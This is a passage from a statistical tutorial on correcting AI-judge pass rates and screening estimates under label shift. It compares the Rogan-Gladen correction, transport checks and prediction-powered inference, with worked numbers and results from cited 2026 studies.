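This test reliably detects the hidden case but can miss smaller conflicts. Suppose the true prevalence in deployment A is 0.27 and sensitivity has fallen to 0.62, so the unlabeled estimate is still 0.20. With the sample sizes above, a two-sided 5 percent test would miss the conflict about three times in four. The combined estimate would then be too low by 4.6 percentage points on average, with a standard error of only 2.6 points. A one-sided test of sensitivity on the same labels would detect the change roughly two times in three. Before pooling, the team should therefore check for changes within each class as well as compare the two prevalences.

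Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, suggest reporting how the conclusion depends on the unknown bias. They calculate confidence intervals, each allowing for a larger bias than the last, and define the *b-value* as the bias at which the combined result stops being significant. In the case where the audit and the unlabeled estimate both give 0.20, a simple version of this calculation shows that prevalence is above 10 percent unless the unlabeled estimate is biased by more than about 8 percentage points. That corresponds to a drift budget of about 0.06 per score bin.

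### When a small audit finds nothing

Suppose 100 random labels from deployment A include 20 positives, of which the classifier flagged 16. Both counts are exactly what we would expect under label shift. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.29 for prevalence and 0.56 to 0.94 for sensitivity. The audit rules out the hidden case, but the classifier could still be missing 40 percent of positives now instead of 20.

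Showing that little has changed takes more labels than detecting a large change. If sensitivity is still 0.80, a team needs about 440 positives to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it has fallen by less than 5 points. At a prevalence of 0.20, that means labeling about 2,200 randomly chosen cases. A team that can't label that many should report the confidence interval for sensitivity and use it as the allowed range when calculating bounds on the prevalence.

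A rare new class may also be missing from the sample. If none of 100 random cases belongs to a new class, that class could still make up almost 3 percent of deployment. The audit may miss a failure at one hospital if it includes only five of that hospital's patients. An audit that compares only flags cannot rule out changes in the scores on either side of the threshold, which matter if the team uses the scores to rank patients.

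The result also applies only to the period the cases came from. An audit completed before omicron arrived could not have shown that loss of smell would become much rarer among infected people. Regular small audits help, and if they all use the same design, the team can add up the counts for each class. At a prevalence of 0.20, twenty random labels a week provide about 208 positives in a year, enough to detect a lasting fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70. A change that lasted only a few weeks could still go unnoticed.

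## Correcting the verdicts of AI judges as a worked case

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, because human grading is slow and expensive. The grading model, or *AI judge*, marks each answer as correct or incorrect, and many evaluations report only its pass rate, the share of answers it marks correct. Since the judge makes mistakes, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the pass rate the way epidemiologists correct screening test results. People label a calibration set of answers, the analyst uses it to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the Rogan-Gladen formula converts the pass rate on new answers into an estimate of accuracy.

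The running example fits this case if we treat correct answers as positives and passes as flags. The judge passes 80 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of incorrect ones, so a pass rate of 24 percent gives a corrected accuracy of 20 percent.

Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that, given the true label, the probability of each verdict is the same for the calibration answers and the new ones. This is the label shift assumption applied to the verdict. They justify it by noting that teams usually use the same judge and prompt for both sets. But sensitivity also depends on which correct answers the judge receives. If a judge often rejects correct proofs that are long, its sensitivity will be lower for a model that writes long proofs, even though the judge is the same.

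### When only the share of correct answers changes

If the assumption holds, the correction has a real advantage over its competitors. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and a model with an accuracy of 0.50. They then varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set. In large samples, their formulas give these estimates:

| Method | What must stay the same | Calibration share 0.25 | Calibration share 0.50 | Calibration share 0.75 |
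|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | (No calibration) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Calibration labels alone | Share of correct answers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Average gap between label and verdict | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Conditional calibration | Share correct among passed and among failed answers | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

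Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate is right in every column.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same pattern in real data. They used 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, to compare the Rogan-Gladen correction with their own *score calibration*, which learns the expected human label for each judge score and averages these over the new answers. They varied the share of positive labels in the calibration set from 0.30 to 0.70, while the share in the test set was about 0.51. The Rogan-Gladen correction had a mean absolute bias below 0.007 throughout. Score calibration was too low by 0.14 when the calibration share was 0.30 and too high by 0.14 when it was 0.70. When the shares matched, score calibration had the smaller error, 0.009 compared with 0.032, because it uses the full score and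 avoids dividing by a small number.

This experiment changes only the class balance of the calibration set. The distribution of the judge's verdicts within each class stays the same, so label shift holds by construction, as it did when Lipton and colleagues removed fives from a set of digits. The result confirms that the formula works when label shift holds, but it doesn't show whether a judge makes the same errors on a different model's answers.

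### One calibration set for several models

Teams want to reuse a calibration set so they can evaluate another model without new human labels. But a judge's error rates can differ between two models that are equally accurate. One model may make obvious mistakes and the other subtle ones. One may write in a longer or more confident style that the judge tends to favor, or the judge may favor answers from the model it is built on.

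Suppose a second model also has an accuracy of 0.20, but the judge is more lenient toward its style and passes 90 percent of its correct answers and 20 percent of its incorrect ones. The pass rate is then 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 0.34. The second model appears 14 percentage points better than the first, although they are equally accurate.

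Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct one. Fiedler calibrated the judge on Qwen's answers only. For the biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

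| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Pass rate | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Corrected accuracy, using Qwen's calibration | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| True accuracy | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The corrected figures put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 49 points, but Gemma was actually 5 points ahead. By the error formula from the previous section, the differences in sensitivity and specificity account for about 46 of the 52 points by which the correction underestimated Gemma, and sampling error can explain the rest.

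Fiedler recommends reporting *Youden's index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, for each model. The index is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so a low value makes the correction unstable, and a difference between models is a sign that they should not share calibration data. The difference was clear in biology, where the index was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. On the mathematics questions, the confidence interval for the difference in the index included zero. But shared calibration still put Gemma 9 points behind Qwen, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, even though the two models were practically tied.

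The index can also miss a difference completely. In the example of the lenient judge, the index is 0.70 for both models because sensitivity rose by as much as specificity fell, but the estimate is wrong by 14 points. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

Accounting for uncertainty in the measured error rates does not solve this problem. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit, and makes the test stricter to allow for error in the judge's measured rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) restricts those rates to ranges calculated from the human labels. This resembles a drift budget, but the ranges cover only sampling error and narrow as the team labels more answers. Both methods assume that the labeled and unlabeled answers come from the same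 model. If they come from different models, more calibration labels can make a wrong estimate look more certain.

### What the unlabeled verdicts can reveal

With yes-or-no verdicts, the only check that unlabeled answers allow is whether the corrected accuracy falls between 0 and 1. The biology result passes this check despite being off by 52 points, because Qwen's calibration allows any pass rate between about 0.61 and 0.99, and Gemma's was 0.70.

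If the judge also gives scores, the team can run a goodness-of-fit test, which would reject deployment B because of its excess of middle scores. The new model may be writing more partly right answers, but the excess may also have a trivial cause. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that a judge's output received a score of 0.5 if it contained no readable number. Up to 21 percent of one judge's outputs were unreadable in this way, and rewording the prompt changed the rate from 2 to 11 percent. A team should therefore count unreadable outputs separately before it interprets an excess of middle scores.

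Neither check can detect incorrect answers that now look exactly like correct ones. Suppose the new model's true accuracy is 0.10, and one in nine of its incorrect answers looks exactly like a correct one to the judge. The scores then match those from deployment A exactly, and the corrected accuracy is 0.20, twice the true value. Only a third of the answers the judge passes are correct, instead of two thirds.

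Judges are prone to this kind of error. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found that the three best judges made 60 to 65 percent of their errors by accepting incorrect answers. Selection can make the problem worse, because developers who try many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest judge score will tend to pick one whose bad answers look good. A good fit then deserves less trust, as it does in fraud detection.

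Afrin and Shihab also tested a label-shift correction on real changes of task. For eight judges and eight tasks, such as mathematics, summarization and programming, they applied the calibration from each task to every other. When they created label shift artificially, EM with unlabeled scores reduced the squared error of the judges' probabilities from 0.233 to 0.214. On the real transfers, it increased the error by an average of 0.023 compared with the raw scores, and it increased the error in 49 percent of cases.

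The paper concludes that a change of task is not label shift, which is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Each correction on the real tasks used only 24 labeled source answers and 16 unlabeled new ones, and the confidence interval for the average change included zero, so noise may partly explain why the corrections failed. The evidence is clearer that labeling the 16 new answers and using them to rescale the judge's probabilities works better. With this method, the error fell by 0.171 and increased in only 9 percent of transfers.

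### The transport check

Landesberg and Narayan test whether a calibration still works by labeling some answers from every model they evaluate. They first use labeled answers from a base model to learn f(S), the expected label for an answer with judge score S. They then label about 50 to 200 answers from the new model and calculate the average of

label − f(S).

If this average differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the calibration does not hold for the new model. The team then has to recalibrate with labels from that model or avoid reporting an absolute score.

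They tried the check on answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and the more expensive GPT-5 providing the reference labels in place of people. A calibration from Llama 3.3 70B passed for the same model with a different random seed or a different prompt, and for a larger model. It failed for a version instructed to be unhelpful, whose true average was 0.31 below its calibrated average on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, GPT-4o mini graded its own code, and the calibrated scores were too high by 0.065.

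The transport check requires the expected label at each score, estimated from the source data, to be right on average in deployment. Under label shift, those expected labels change whenever accuracy changes, so the check does not test label shift itself. In deployment A, the expected labels average 0.346, which is the covariate-shift estimate. If label shift held and the true accuracy were 0.20, the check would still find a gap of −0.146. The unhelpful version's failure therefore doesn't show that the judge's errors changed for answers of the same quality, because its answers were also much worse.

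To test the Rogan-Gladen correction, the analyst should first rescale the expected labels to match the estimated accuracy. For deployment A, the rescaled values are 0.034, 0.111 and 0.667, which average 0.20. If the true accuracy is 0.10 because some incorrect answers look correct, the true labels minus the expected labels average −0.10. Labeling 100 random answers gives an estimate of this gap with a standard error of about 0.03.

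The average gap can be zero even when there are errors, if they cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking the gap within each tenth of the score range. The class-by-class comparison from the previous section serves the same purpose. If the main worry is bad answers that look good, passed answers are the most informative to label. In the example, a team could label 20 of them and reject label shift if nine or fewer are correct. This rule has a false alarm rate of about 4 percent and detects the problem 91 percent of the time. The team still needs to label some failed answers to find correct ones that the judge rejects.

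### Prediction-powered inference and its cost

Once a team has labels from the evaluated model, it no longer has to assume label shift. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the judge's pass rate on all the answers and subtracts the judge's average error on a labeled random sample of them:

accuracy = pass rate on all answers − average of (verdict − label) on the labeled answers.

In the example where bad answers look good, the judge passes 24 percent of the labeled answers on average, while people accept 10 percent. The judge's average error is therefore 0.14, and subtracting it gives an estimate of 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10, which is correct. The method failed in the table from Lee and colleagues only because the share of correct answers differed between the calibration answers and the evaluated ones. Drawing the calibration answers at random from the evaluated model's own answers prevents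 this.

A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI++ reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples when the labeled examples are chosen at random and the verdict is yes or no. They also prove that even the untuned version has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, labeling 10 percent of the 414 to 494 answer pairs in each comparison. The 90 percent confidence intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is too wide to be useful.

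If the labels come from the evaluated model, the Rogan-Gladen correction can be worse than ignoring the judge and using the labels to measure accuracy directly. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches with a fixed number of labels. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, calibrating the judge gives lower variance only if both exceed about 0.85, even at an accuracy of 0.50, which favors calibration most. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

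The advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that many models can share its labels. Suppose a team has 1,000 labels for ten models, each with an accuracy of 0.20, and can run the judge on as many answers as it likes:

| Method | Labels | Standard error per model if label shift holds | Bias for a model with the lenient verdicts described above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | 1,000 shared, half of them correct answers | 0.016 | 0.14 |
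| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 100 per model | 0.030 | None |
| Labels alone | 100 per model | 0.040 | None |

Prediction-powered inference would need about 350 labels per model, or 3,500 in total, to match the standard error of 0.016. Each additional model would need another 350 labels, while the shared calibration would need none. Sharing the calibration therefore saves many labels, but in this example it could introduce a bias almost nine times the standard error.

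Prediction-powered inference also depends on its labeled sample. On the biology questions, Fiedler found that it correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 5. Three of the four confidence intervals excluded the true difference. All four used the same random split of the questions into calibration and test sets, so one unlucky split may explain the errors.

A team cannot avoid the cost by using one model's labels in prediction-powered inference for another. Fiedler proves that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, removing the bias requires dividing the difference between their pass rates by Youden's index. The result is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which is wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the models.
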